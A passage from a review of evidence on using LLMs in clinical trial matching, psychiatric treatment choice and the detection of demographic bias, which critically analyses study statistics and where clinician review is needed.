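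Staff working alone missed many eligible patients. They may have misread charts or run out of time to read them, since both groups screened for a set period, and the trial can't distinguish these explanations. The distinction hardly matters to a hospital with too few screeners, but a team that already reads every chart would probably gain less from the tool. The trial also didn't measure RECTIFIER's sensitivity, because staff checked its judgments only for the patients it flagged. The 54 enrollments are too few to say much about whether the tool favored any group of patients. Three of the researchers hold shares in the company AIwithCare.

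The trial did test the proposed arrangement, though, which is rare. A patient whom RECTIFIER rejected got no call, and no clinician had to approve the rejection.

### A tumor board that ran its own search

*Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*, an August 2026 review, noted that no one had yet shown whether TrialGPT's gains would carry over to routine work. A month later, *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reported on TrialGPT's successor, TrialGPT 2.0, which is designed to assess whether a trial is worth recommending as well as whether the patient qualifies.

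From February to July 2026, a tumor board at the University of Illinois Cancer Center, where specialists discuss treatment based on a tumor's genetics, used TrialGPT 2.0 in 27 cases. Clinicians searched for trials as usual while the AI searched from the same case summary, and the board then chose from both lists. It recommended 54 trials, of which the AI alone had found 37, the clinicians alone 9, and both 8. Only the AI's search had found any of the recommended trials in ten cases, and only the clinicians' search had in three.

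By this count the AI found 83% of the recommended trials, but the count excludes any trials missed by both searches. Checking the AI against the clinicians' search is a harder test. The AI found only 8 of the 17 recommended trials that the clinicians found, or 47%. The clinicians found a smaller share of the AI's trials, 8 of 45, though they may have stopped looking once they had a good option.

Ecologists estimate an animal population by trapping twice and counting how many animals they catch both times. The same method applied to the two trial searches gives 45 × 17 / 8, or about 96 suitable trials, some 42 of which neither search found. That figure of 42 is very rough because the numbers are small and the method assumes the two searches were independent, which is doubtful. Most patients can join only one trial at a time, so missing a third option matters much less than missing the only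 one.

Fang and colleagues examined the three cases in which the AI contributed nothing. In one, it excluded a patient from a trial of first-line treatment because the record showed earlier chemotherapy. The clinicians saw that doctors had given that chemotherapy after mistaking the lung tumor for the spread of another cancer, so the lung tumor itself was effectively untreated. In another, the protocol required the cancer to have progressed on a certain drug with no other treatment since, but the patient had received another treatment. The AI rejected the trial, and the clinicians kept it for discussion. The AI may well have been right here, but the researchers didn't follow patients through to enrollment, so it isn't known whether the patient would have been admitted to the trial.

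The opposite problem was much more common. TrialGPT 2.0 suggested 339 trials for the 27 patients. The board judged only 12 of them ineligible but declined to recommend another 282, often because the patient was too frail for the treatment, standard care was better, or there was little evidence linking the drug to the patient's mutation. If the suggestions had gone directly to patients, each patient would have received about a dozen on average, most of which the board would not have recommended.

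In a second part of the study, clinicians at the National Cancer Institute judged 100 patients against all nine trials in a portfolio. They saw TrialGPT 2.0's output first for half of the patients and worked without it for the other half. The worst errors were complete reversals, where a reviewer rated an unsuitable trial as highly recommended or a highly recommended trial as a low fit.

| Out of 900 patient-trial pairs | Unsuitable trial highly recommended | Highly recommended trial dismissed |
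|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 14 | 2 |
| Clinicians with TrialGPT 2.0 | 1 | 4 |
| TrialGPT 2.0 alone | 8 | 3 |

With the AI's help, clinicians made far fewer false matches and took 55% less time over each patient's trials. They didn't lose fewer good matches. Two against four is too small a difference to show that they lost more, but the improvement is all on the side that review can reach. (The clinicians' own readings also helped to define the right answers, which flatters both clinician rows.)

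Running the two searches in parallel exposed the AI's misses in Chicago. If the board had only reviewed the AI's list, it would not have seen the nine trials that the clinicians found on their own. Parallel work may also lead to better decisions. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (Qian, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of studies across health care in which clinicians who weighed the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than those who worked in sequence with it. But a full second search gives up most of the labor the AI saves, so it makes more sense as an occasional test than as a daily routine.

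### Which steps can run without review

Ranking does no harm if staff read the whole list, but in practice they read the top, so the ranking determines which patients they consider. NIH-TrialBench is a set of 126 synthetic cases that Fang and colleagues built around known target trials. TrialGPT 2.0's top ten included at least one trial that clinicians would recommend in 95% of these cases, but it included the target trial in only 70%, compared with 43% for ChatGPT-5.5. Ranking can run without review, but a cutoff on the ranking is a form of exclusion and needs the same safeguards as other exclusions.

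It is harder to decide whether a clinician should review first-pass exclusions. Jin and colleagues write that experts should always be in the loop, and Qian argues that a model's output in recruitment is rarely actionable without human review. But a model's rejections already take effect without review, because nobody contacts the patients it rejects. This was true in the Boston trial, even though it had a staff check. The evidence supports unreviewed exclusion where charts would otherwise realistically go unread or be read badly by a hurried screener. It is much weaker for a specialist team with nine trials and time to consider each patient. In that setting, TrialGPT 2.0 alone matched the consensus in 89% of pairs, compared with 94% for unaided clinicians. A missed match also harms a patient with advanced cancer and no good treatment left far more than someone whose heart failure is already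 under control.

Where a hospital lets the model exclude patients, it should exclude only those the model rates lowest. At the National Cancer Institute, TrialGPT 2.0 failed to give its top rating to 15 of the 118 highly recommended pairs, but it put 12 of those in its middle category, "possible match". Staff who read both categories would have missed only three. The audit should cover a random sample of rejected charts, the charts just under the cutoff, and any patient who reached the trial by another route, such as a doctor's referral. Checking that last group takes almost no effort and works like the second search in Chicago.

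Screening patients again later also takes little effort. *Toward an AI Reasoning-Enabled System for Patient-Clinical Trial Matching* (Leach, Klusty and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that treats eligibility as changeable and suggests steps that could make a patient eligible later. Rescreening catches patients whose circumstances have changed, but a model that misread a criterion the first time will probably misread it again.

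Final eligibility is different because a false match can injure a patient. One of the three false matches in San Antonio was a patient whose heart disease had recently worsened and whom the protocol excluded for safety. In PANCR-AI, each of the three models accepted 7 to 8% of the pairs that the oncologists had ruled out, even with the criteria missing from the reports set aside. A model working from old notes can't supply current blood test or examination results, so someone has to obtain them and check them against the full protocol before the patient receives an experimental drug.

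None of these studies used a model to obtain consent, so they offer no evidence for automating it. A better match rate wouldn't provide that evidence either, because patients who match a trial may still not enroll. When the Boston navigators phoned people who qualified according to their records, more than nine in ten did not enroll.

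## Psychiatric treatment guidance

Psychiatrists have no list of criteria that settles which drug a depressed patient should try next. Experienced psychiatrists often choose differently, so it is hard to tell whether a model's advice is wrong, or whether a reviewer who overrules it has made things better. Matching patients to cancer trials is easier to judge because a trial protocol lists who may join, and oncologists can mostly agree on whether a model's match is correct.

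### Why there is no answer key

No blood test or scan can confirm that one antidepressant suits a patient better than another. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust et al., 2026) explains that biological tests in psychiatry mostly rule out other explanations, and that clinicians otherwise depend on what patients report and how they behave. Clinicians don't always agree even on a diagnosis. In field trials of the current US diagnostic manual, their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the disorder.

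Jafari and colleagues asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 replies that GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and two other LLMs had written to invented mental health messages. The psychiatrists used the same detailed scoring guide, but their intraclass correlation (1 for perfect agreement, around 0 for none) was only 0.09 to 0.30, and researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, and least about attention deficit disorder. In interviews, they described different priorities, such as putting safety first or keeping the person engaged. An average of their scores would reflect none of these views. With only three raters, the study can't show how widely psychiatrists in general disagree.

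Discussion can bring psychiatrists closer to agreement. In *Next-Step Treatment Options for Treatment-Resistant Depression* (2026), ten psychiatrists at the Mayo Clinic reached strong consensus on what to try after three antidepressants had failed, but only after three survey rounds with group discussions in between. Their preferences also shifted when details such as the patient's age changed. Colleagues who talk between votes aren't judging independently, so their consensus is weak evidence that psychiatrists elsewhere would choose the same treatments.

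The patient's recovery would be a better test of a treatment recommendation than expert opinion, but it is slow and hard to interpret. According to *Prediction of 12-Week Remission in Patients With Depressive Disorder*, only 30 to 40% of patients reach remission within 12 weeks on a first antidepressant. A patient who is still depressed after three months may have received a sensible drug, and we can't know how that patient would have responded to another.

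Predicting who will respond is also difficult. *Blocking the Reflection* describes a model for choosing among ten antidepressants, based on 9,042 patients, with an area under the curve of 0.65. Given one patient who responded and one who didn't, such a model ranks the responder higher 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the 12-week study, when reasoning LLMs predicted that a patient would not recover, they were right more than 75% of the time. But if 60 to 70% of patients don't recover within 12 weeks anyway, predicting that no one will recover would be right almost as often.

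### Choosing the next drug for bipolar depression

People with bipolar disorder have depressive episodes as well as manic ones, and specialists disagree about how to treat the depression. *Clinical decision support for bipolar depression using large language models* (Perlis, Goldberg and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 Turbo could pick the next drug. The model is long out of date, but the study is still useful because it counted bad choices as well as good ones.

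The researchers generated 50 vignettes from treatment patterns in hospital records. Each included the patient's other illnesses, current and past medications, and the course of the disorder. Three experts, each with more than 20 years of practice in mood disorders, ranked the five best and five worst next treatments for each vignette. The drug with the best average ranking was labeled the "optimal" choice, and a drug was labeled poor if any expert listed it among the five worst.

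The researchers gave the model each vignette 20 times, varying the patient's race and gender to check for bias, and the model returned a ranked list of five treatments each time. They ran the full set once with an excerpt from the US Veterans Administration's 2023 treatment guideline in the prompt and once without. For comparison, 27 community clinicians, mostly psychiatrists and psychiatric nurse practitioners, ranked treatments for a random selection of the vignettes.

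| | GPT-4 with guideline | GPT-4 without guideline | Community clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal drug ranked first | 50.8% | 23.4% | 23.0% |
| Optimal drug in the top three | 84.4% | 72.4% | 49.0% |
| Optimal drug in the top five | 94.9% | 90.6% | 58.4% |
| At least one poor drug in the top five | 12.0% | 10.8% | 22.0% |

(Perlis and colleagues give the clinicians' rate of poor choices as 22.0% in their text but 24.4% in their table.)

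The guideline more than doubled how often the model ranked the optimal drug first, but lists containing a poor drug were no less common. Perlis and colleagues nevertheless write that adding such knowledge makes contraindicated recommendations less likely. They base this on an earlier study of a different illness, and their own comparison barely supports it. The total number of poor drugs fell from about 140 to 120 among 5,000 recommendations, because 32 lists contained two poor drugs without the guideline and none did with it.

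The percentages are also less precise than they look, because the 1,000 runs came from only 50 vignettes. If repeated runs of a vignette always gave the same result, the effective sample would be 50, and the 95% intervals would widen to about 37–65% for the optimal choice (from 48–54%) and 5–24% for poor choices (from 10–14%). The model with the guideline would still be better than the clinicians at finding the optimal drug, but its advantage in avoiding poor ones would be uncertain.

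The experts barely agreed with one another. Kappa between pairs of experts was 0.10 to 0.22, compared with 0.31 between the guideline-prompted model and the panel's combined choice. The higher figure doesn't show that the model chooses treatments better than the experts do, because a combined ranking averages out individual preferences. That makes it easier to agree with than any single expert, particularly for a model working from a published guideline.

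A system acting without review would presumably prescribe its first choice. The 12% figure counts a poor drug anywhere in the top five, so the rate for first choices can't be higher and is probably lower. The other two experts would also have accepted some of those drugs. But review by a typical clinician might not be much of a safeguard. The community clinicians listed poor drugs about twice as often as the model did, and a reviewer who would have suggested the same drug is unlikely to reject it. Perlis and colleagues also cite earlier work in which AI tools led psychiatric clinicians to make incorrect choices.

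### Harmful suggestions in major depression

In the earlier study, *Application of GPT-4 to select next-step antidepressant treatment in major depression*, Perlis (2023) gave GPT-4 ten vignettes of adults whose first antidepressant hadn't worked, and ran each one five times. The model had to rate every listed drug from "best choice" to "bad choice" or contraindicated.

The model rated an optimal drug as a best choice in 38 of the 50 runs (76%). Clinicians in a previous survey selected an optimal drug for 36% of the same vignettes. But in 24 runs (48%), the model also rated a poor or contraindicated drug as good or best, and this happened at least once for eight of the ten vignettes. That 48% isn't comparable with the 12% in the bipolar study, because the model named only five drugs there, whereas here it could rate any number of drugs as good.

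Some of the errors were basic. In one run, the model's answer included a warning that bupropion can make seizures more likely, but still listed it as a good option for a patient who had already had seizures. For patients with obesity, the model often favored drugs that cause weight gain. It also listed drug interactions that don't exist, such as between common antidepressants and the antibiotic amoxicillin.

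Catching an error like the bupropion one doesn't require psychiatrists to agree on the best drug. The seizures were in the vignette, so a fixed rule or a pharmacist could have blocked the prescription. But a fixed rule can't catch a contraindication that nobody recorded, or a drug that is a poor choice for the patient without being contraindicated.

Perlis, Verhaak and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical decision support for pharmacologic management of treatment-resistant depression*, later tested a much smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, with a summary of treatment guidelines in its prompt. Two experts ranked treatments for each of 20 vignettes. The model put the experts' optimal choice first in 114 of 320 runs (35.6%), while community clinicians did so in 12 of 91 attempts (13.2%).

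The researchers also gave the vignettes to a second group of expert psychopharmacologists, who picked the first group's optimal choice in 9 of 140 attempts (6.4%). Because the specialists disagreed this much, the model's 36% isn't evidence that it succeeded or failed.

In this study, the model never chose a treatment that the experts had listed as poor or contraindicated. That is encouraging, but if the repeated runs add no new information, zero such choices in 20 vignettes is still compatible with a true rate of about 14%.

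### What newer models recommend

*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) tested models without an answer key. Forty-one models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered open questions about treatment for 19 mental health vignettes, each written as if by a clinician, a relative or the patient. In a separate test, 29 of the models rated long lists of treatments as initial choices for the same cases, from −3 (harmful or clearly wrong) to +3 (excellent). Comparing the answers with the ratings shows whether a model recommends treatments that it rates poorly itself.

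Between 3% and 14% of each model's recommendations were treatments it had scored below zero. Many of these treatments were reasonable later options, so recommending them did not contradict their scores. For obsessive-compulsive disorder, for example, models recommended the antipsychotic aripiprazole in 85% of answers to clinicians, although its average score as an initial choice was −0.3. Of the 293 answers that mentioned aripiprazole or a similar drug, risperidone, 291 described the drug as an addition to other treatment or as something to try after a partial response.

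A psychiatrist reading such an answer would understand the condition attached to the drug recommendation, but software that extracted the drug's name and turned it into an order could omit that condition. A model that gives good written advice could therefore still be unsafe as an automatic prescriber, and a developer would have to test the actual orders.

The advice also depends on the diagnosis. All 41 models suggested lisdexamfetamine, a stimulant, for binge-eating disorder. The models that did the scoring rated it below zero for bulimia, anorexia and bipolar disorder, where it carries significant risks. But people with other conditions can also lose control over eating, and a patient may not know which condition they have. The audit couldn't test whether the models would distinguish these patients, because the vignettes were textbook cases and the clinician's version always named the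 diagnosis when there was one. *Artificial Intelligence for Management of Major Depression* describes a planned tool for recommending antidepressants that also assumes the diagnosis has already been made, by a clinician or another AI system.

Flathers and colleagues cite research showing that a model's depression recommendations can shift without any change to its weights or prompt. A service would need to keep testing its model after validating it, because the earlier results may no longer hold.

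### The missing trial

There appears to be no published randomized trial of an LLM that chooses antidepressants on its own or helps clinicians choose them. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, a systematic review, identified 14 studies of LLM decision support in mental health, of which 13 used vignettes and one was a simulated training exercise. *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 9,923 real inpatient records, but it tested diagnosis rather than drug choice.

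PETRUSHKA is a machine-learning program, not an LLM, that suggests three antidepressants based on the patient's symptoms, history and preferences. Psychiatric News Alert's *Patients Are More Likely to Continue Antidepressants Chosen by a Decision-Support Tool* (2026) describes a randomized trial of the program in 540 adults with depression in Brazil, Canada and the UK. After eight weeks, 17% of those treated with the program's help had stopped their antidepressant, compared with 27% under usual care.

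The effect on depression is less clear. Patients in the PETRUSHKA group reported fewer symptoms at 24 weeks but not at eight, and they knew the tool had helped choose their drug. Assessors who didn't know how the drug had been chosen found no significant difference at either point, and much of the symptom data was missing. Andrea Cipriani, who led the trial, said in ConsultantLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation* that the trial couldn't separate the benefit of the tool from the benefit of asking patients what they wanted.

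Clinicians were still treating the patients in PETRUSHKA, so the trial doesn't support automatic prescribing. Neither does *Artificial Intelligence in Depression Medication Enhancement*, a cluster-randomized trial of another depression tool that clinicians used. But PETRUSHKA does show that researchers can test treatment advice without first agreeing on the right drug. Such testing is also easier for depression treatment than in Kenyan primary care, where treatment failed in only 2% of patients. People stop taking antidepressants so often that a trial with a few hundred patients can detect a worthwhile difference.

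A trial of removing clinician review would have to be larger, but it would still be feasible. If 17% of patients stop their drug when a clinician approves the model's choice, and an increase of up to 5 percentage points would be acceptable, the trial would need about 900 patients per group by the standard non-inferiority formula. That trial would be far too small to rule out an increase in rare harms such as suicide.

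### What Therabot's staff did

Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to a waiting list or to Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth College. Symptoms improved significantly more with Therabot, both after four weeks of daily prompts to use it and after another four weeks without prompts. Staff monitored the conversations throughout, so the trial, often cited as evidence for automated therapy, did not test the chatbot without supervision.

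According to *Mental Health AI Chatbot Rivals Human* (2025), a press account, the investigators and trained clinicians read all of Therabot's responses and contacted the participant directly if one was inappropriate. Participants had already seen a reply by the time it was corrected, so this review was retrospective. How much it protected them depends on how quickly staff read the messages, and the trial's abstract doesn't report the delay.

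Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as participants expressing suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, including some that gave medical advice. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports 106 participants, presumably the group that received Therabot. They sent an average of 260 messages each, or roughly 27,000 altogether. If Therabot answered each message once, staff corrected about one reply in 2,000, but they stepped in 28 times overall, or about once for every four participants.

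The 15 safety interventions weren't necessarily responses to errors by Therabot. Staff may have wanted to speak to a participant who mentioned suicide even if Therabot had replied well. But the trial can't show what would have happened if staff hadn't intervened. It also compared Therabot with a waiting list, so part of the benefit could come from regular contact with anything helpful, including attentive staff. According to DHInsights (2025), the researchers caution that such tools are far from ready for unsupervised use.

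### Which psychiatric decisions could go unreviewed

Giving general information about a drug carries the least risk, and chatbots already do it without review. In *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions*, Hish, Nagendran and Compton (2026) tested a specialized model on patients' questions about the antidepressant escitalopram. They knew of no earlier study that did this for psychiatric drugs. They also point out that public sources on these drugs are inconsistent and sometimes wrong, so an imperfect model could still be an improvement.

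General models seem to give patients fairly cautious answers. In the audit by Flathers and colleagues, 95% of answers to patients and relatives recommended seeing a professional. Those answers included a dose in only 4 of 82 mentions of an antipsychotic for obsessive-compulsive disorder, compared with 80 of 211 in answers to clinicians. But patients' questions can quickly move from information, such as whether a drug often causes nausea in the first week, to treatment decisions, such as whether to stop taking the drug because of nausea.

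Continuing a stable prescription looks like the most promising decision to automate, and Legion Health is automating it in Utah. A clinician has already chosen the drug, so the model only has to check whether anything has changed. The vignette studies by Perlis and colleagues provide no direct evidence on this, because they all tested the choice of the next treatment. *ChatGPT Clinical Use in Mental Health Care*, a scoping review, includes a study in which ChatGPT did about as well as professionals at planning how to take patients off benzodiazepines, which is a different task from deciding whether to continue a drug.

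An unchanged prescription doesn't prove that the patient is stable. Hish and colleagues note that nearly half of patients with major psychiatric disorders don't take their medication fully as prescribed. Others may keep renewing an antidepressant that has never worked well. A safe renewal system would have to ask about symptoms, missed doses, new drugs and pregnancy, and refer patients to a clinician if their answers suggest a problem. Researchers would need to measure how many patients with problems the system failed to refer, as well as how often a psychiatrist agreed with its renewals.

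The evidence doesn't support choosing or changing a drug on AI advice without a clinician's review. The vignette results are promising enough to justify trials with a clinician in charge, particularly where patients would otherwise see someone with little psychiatric training. PETRUSHKA worked better in primary care settings in Brazil and the UK than in the Canadian psychiatric setting. Easy cases may also make LLMs look more reliable than they are. According to the same scoping review, ChatGPT's advice got worse in complex cases, such as the management of schizophrenia, and was sometimes potentially harmful.

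Suicide risk is the hardest decision to validate. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Mental Health* describes a study in which older GPT models matched or outperformed professionals on vignettes about suicide. Matching professionals is weak evidence that a model can predict suicide, because a meta-analysis cited by Jafari and colleagues found that clinicians' judgment predicts it only slightly better than chance. Clinicians can still respond to a warning by calling the patient, asking more questions and arranging care, as Therabot's staff could.

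The chatbots' crisis responses were unreliable in both the late-life depression benchmark and the ChatGPT Health test. No study here shows that a model can safely manage someone at risk of suicide by itself. But without an AI reply, people often get no reply, especially at night, which is a reason to have the model answer immediately and alert a person at the same time. Developers would then need to test how many people at risk the model fails to flag, and how long those it flags wait for a human.

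## Whether recommendations change with the patient's race, sex or language

When several treatments are defensible, as they often are in psychiatry, a model could favor one for White patients and another for Black patients without ever giving advice that looks wrong. Researchers look for this with **counterfactual tests**, in which they change only the patient's race, sex, income or a similar detail in a written case and compare the model's answers. Nobody can change only one such detail in a real patient, but testing a model this way takes little time or money.

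If the answers differ by more than the model's answers to the same case normally do, the changed detail caused the difference. The test can't show why the model responded to that detail or which answer was better. Some differences are medically justified. A woman with abdominal pain may need a pregnancy test that a man doesn't, and a doctor might reasonably admit a homeless patient with pneumonia but let a patient with housing recover at home. Clinicians should therefore decide which differences are acceptable before they see the results.

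The test also detects only differences caused by the label. Real patients from different groups may describe the same illness in different words, and Gourabathina and colleagues found that a more emotional or colloquial tone made models' triage advice less accurate.

### Identical symptoms, different diagnoses

McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, wrote 1,152 vignettes about patients with signs of anorexia nervosa, half of them clear cases and half ambiguous. The opening description varied the patient's sex, race or ethnicity, age group, income, English proficiency and whether they lived in a city. The researchers asked ten models for the single most likely diagnosis, using a cheaper and a more capable model from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral.

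In the clear cases, the models almost always answered anorexia, whoever the patient was. In the ambiguous ones, the diagnosis depended heavily on race or ethnicity ("Latine" is a gender-neutral term for Latino):

| Patient | Diagnosed with anorexia | Diagnosed with major depression |
|---|---|---|
| White | 25.4% | 24.8% |
| Black | 15.6% | 62% |
| Latine | 7.4% | 71% |
| Asian | 46.4% | about 15% (calculated from the overall rates) |

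The models tested by McCalla and colleagues diagnosed depression about 2.5 times as often in Black patients as in White patients, and about 2.9 times as often in Latine patients. McCalla and colleagues write that Black patients were "over 6 times more likely" than White patients to receive the diagnosis, and Latine patients over 9 times, but those figures are odds ratios (6.09 and 9.57), which are much larger than the ratio of the rates when an outcome is common.

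Income and sex mattered less. The models diagnosed anorexia in 20.1% of responses about low-income patients and 27.2% of those about high-income patients, which fits the stereotype of anorexia as an illness of rich people. They diagnosed it less often in women (17.5%) than in men (29.8%), the opposite of the usual stereotype.

The effect of race also depended on the patient's sex. The models never diagnosed depression in 720 responses about White women. Among men, the paper's analysis found that the odds of a depression diagnosis for Black patients were about half those for White patients. The higher overall rate among Black patients must therefore come entirely from women, and the models must have diagnosed depression in at least 74% of responses about Black women. Someone auditing by race alone would conclude that the models diagnose depression more often in Black patients, which is false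 for the men.

None of this shows that the White patients got the right diagnosis. Depression seems at least as good an answer as anorexia in the ambiguous case that the paper prints, where the patient eats less after a stressful event, withdraws socially, has a flat mood and denies any preoccupation with food or weight. The study also seems to use only three ambiguous clinical texts, each repeated with 192 patient descriptions, so its narrow confidence intervals are weak evidence of how the models would handle other cases. Forcing the models to pick one diagnosis probably magnified the differences, since a model that could list both conditions might have given everyone a similar answer.

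### Emergency care and psychiatric treatment

The largest test covers emergency medicine. In the preprint *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) gave nine LLMs 500 invented emergency cases, each in a neutral version and with 23 different patient descriptions. The models had to judge how urgent the case was, which tests to order, whether to admit the patient and whether the patient needed a mental health assessment. The study published in Nature Medicine in 2025 had 1,000 cases in 32 variations and more than 1.7 million responses, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. Half of those cases were real, according to AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI*.

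The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as clinically indicated, according to TechTarget. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients. A higher admission rate for homeless patients may be partly justified, but there is no obvious medical reason to order more CT scans for patients with high incomes.

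The differences varied widely in size. In the preprint, the models rated Black and homeless patients as urgent more often than the neutral version, but by less than 2 percentage points. With hundreds of thousands of responses, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, and only two of the nine models showed a significant difference in urgency when analyzed separately. The gaps in mental health assessments were much larger and appeared in every model. More care isn't always better, because an unnecessary psychiatric assessment takes time and may steer staff towards a psychological explanation for a physical illness.

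*Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (Bouguettaya and colleagues, 2025) examined treatment plans as well as diagnoses. The researchers gave Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and NewMes-15, a specialized medical model, ten psychiatric cases covering five diagnoses. Each case had three versions, one that left out the patient's race, one that implied it, and one that stated that the patient was African American. Two psychologists compared the 120 answers and scored them for bias from 0 to 3.

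*Schizophrenia Diagnoses By Large Language Models Show Highest Likelihood Of Racial Bias*, from MD Psych Foundation, reports that most bias scores for diagnosis were 1.5 or lower, but that the models often proposed worse treatment when the case stated or implied race. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Schizophrenia Diagnoses Have Highest Likelihood of AI Racial Bias, Study Shows* reports that the bias was greatest in the schizophrenia cases. These rankings are weak evidence because there were only about two cases per diagnosis and the psychologists seem to have known which version they were scoring. The small effect on diagnosis doesn't necessarily contradict the eating-disorder study, which found no shift in clear cases.

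Some studies find no difference between racial groups. Hanna, Wakene and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Racial and Ethnic Bias in Text Generation by Large Language Models*, had four LLMs write discharge instructions for 100 hospital visits by patients with HIV, changing only the patient's race or ethnicity. The instructions didn't differ noticeably in tone, reading level or common words, although texts that match on all of these can still recommend different drugs. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, cites one study in which GPT-4 diagnosed all racial groups about equally well and another in which it recommended advanced imaging less often for underrepresented groups.

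### Language

In the eating-disorder vignettes, describing the patient as speaking limited English lowered the odds of an anorexia diagnosis by 18% and raised the odds of a depression diagnosis by 22%. These effects were much smaller than those of race. But the vignettes were all written in fluent English, so they don't show how a patient's own limited English would affect the diagnosis.

Perez-Toro, Dineley and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring biases related to the use of large language models*, studied real speech in three languages. People with depression in London, Barcelona and Amsterdam recorded a short answer about something they were looking forward to and completed a questionnaire about their symptoms. The researchers transcribed the recordings with software, then used seven language models, each combined with a small trained classifier, to predict from about 30 words whether the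 speaker's symptoms were severe. The models were old and mostly small (GPT-2 was one), and weren't used as chatbots.

The researchers repeated the test on data balanced by age, gender or both. Averaged over the seven models, the mean of sensitivity and specificity works out as follows, where guessing would score 50%:

| Data balanced by | English | Spanish | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity only | 62% | 68% | 61% |
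| Severity and age | 65% | 51% | 58% |
| Severity and gender | 55% | 60% | 62% |
| Severity, age and gender | 58% | 57% | 55% |

Perez-Toro and colleagues conclude that the models generally did best in English, but Spanish had the highest average in one version of the test and Dutch in another. Each test set contained only about 31 recordings, so one more correct answer raises a score by about three points. Six of the seven models differed significantly between languages, so a result in English may not carry over to other languages, but the study can't show which language is safest.

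Neither study tested a current chatbot on the same case in two languages. A clinic with many Spanish-speaking patients would need that test, with a clinician confirming that the translation didn't change the medical facts.

### Newer models and corrective prompts

*Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) had already reported bias in GPT-3.5, which tended to predict higher costs and longer hospital stays for White patients than for others with the same condition. GPT-4 was more even on cost, but greater capability doesn't reliably remove such bias. In the eating-disorder study, the odds ratio for a depression diagnosis in Black compared with White patients was lowest for the smaller Llama model (2.69) and highest for the larger Mistral model (11.72).

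Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same child, different risk*, tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.3 Instant, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3. They described two ten-year-olds who differed in one demographic detail and asked the models which child had the higher risk of obesity, all else being equal. The models chose the child from the low-income household in 40 of 42 decisions, and most tended to choose Black and Hispanic children over White ones.

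Obesity is more common among Black and Hispanic children in the United States, so these answers have some basis in fact. However, the children in the prompt were described as equal in every other way, and much of the difference between groups comes from differences in living conditions. Models from Western companies also tended to choose the rural child, while those from Chinese companies tended to choose the urban one, even though all the prompts were in English.

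A developer could try telling the model to ignore irrelevant details. Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz (2025) tested this in *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?*, using six models and two epilepsy cases, one about diagnosis and one about treatment. Each case had a high-status and a low-status version. They ran each version ten times per model, with and without an instruction to remove irrelevant facts before considering the case.

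| Correct answers | High-status patient | Low-status patient | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, no instruction | 58% | 13% | 45 |
| Diagnosis, with instruction | 68% | 42% | 27 |
| Treatment, no instruction | 63% | 38% | 25 |
| Treatment, with instruction | 67% | 58% | 8 |

With the instruction, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed both patients correctly every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's diagnostic accuracy for the low-status patient fell from 30% to 0%. Its gap in treatment accuracy between the two patients shrank from 80 percentage points to 10, partly because its accuracy for the high-status patient fell from 100% to 70%. Without the instruction, Claude Opus 4.5 had no gap in diagnosis because it misdiagnosed both patients every time. Developers therefore have to check accuracy in each group as well as the gap, and test any corrective prompt on the exact model they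 plan to use.

The two versions of each case differed in several ways. In the diagnostic case, one patient was a male banker from Texas and the other an undocumented woman from Mexico in dirty clothes, so the study can't separate the effects of sex, origin and poverty. Sex could be medically relevant in this case, because seizures that resemble epileptic ones but have a psychological cause are more common in women.

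### Why a reviewer won't notice

Suppose 100 White and 100 Black patients have the same borderline symptoms, for which either scanning or waiting is reasonable. A model recommends a scan for 60 of the White patients and 50 of the Black patients. A clinician who reviews the 200 recommendations one at a time has no reason to change any, so the agreement rate could be 100%. Ten more Black patients would have been scanned at the White patients' rate, but the individual records don't show which ones.

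Reviewers may also share the model's bias. McCalla and colleagues cite research in which clinicians were more likely to diagnose depression in women than in men with identical symptoms. A clinician with this bias would find a similarly biased model's recommendations sensible. Review before action therefore offers little protection against this bias, and a service that keeps clinician review still needs to compare recommendations across patient groups.

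Before release, developers can run paired cases through the finished product, using its real prompt and output format. The cases should include ambiguous ones, since every model would have passed on McCalla and colleagues' clear cases alone. Developers should also combine characteristics such as race and sex, and repeat the test whenever the model changes. Paired cases work even where experts disagree about the right drug, as they do for depression, because developers can count how often the recommendation changes without knowing which recommendation is correct.

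Paired cases that differ only in a label, such as the patient's race, would miss unfairness that doesn't depend on that label. McCalla and colleagues describe an older algorithm that allocated extra care according to patients' past health costs, and so gave Black patients lower priority than equally sick White patients. A paired test would have missed this bias because changing the race on a record would not have changed the costs. To detect such unfairness, a service has to compare error and escalation rates between groups of real patients.

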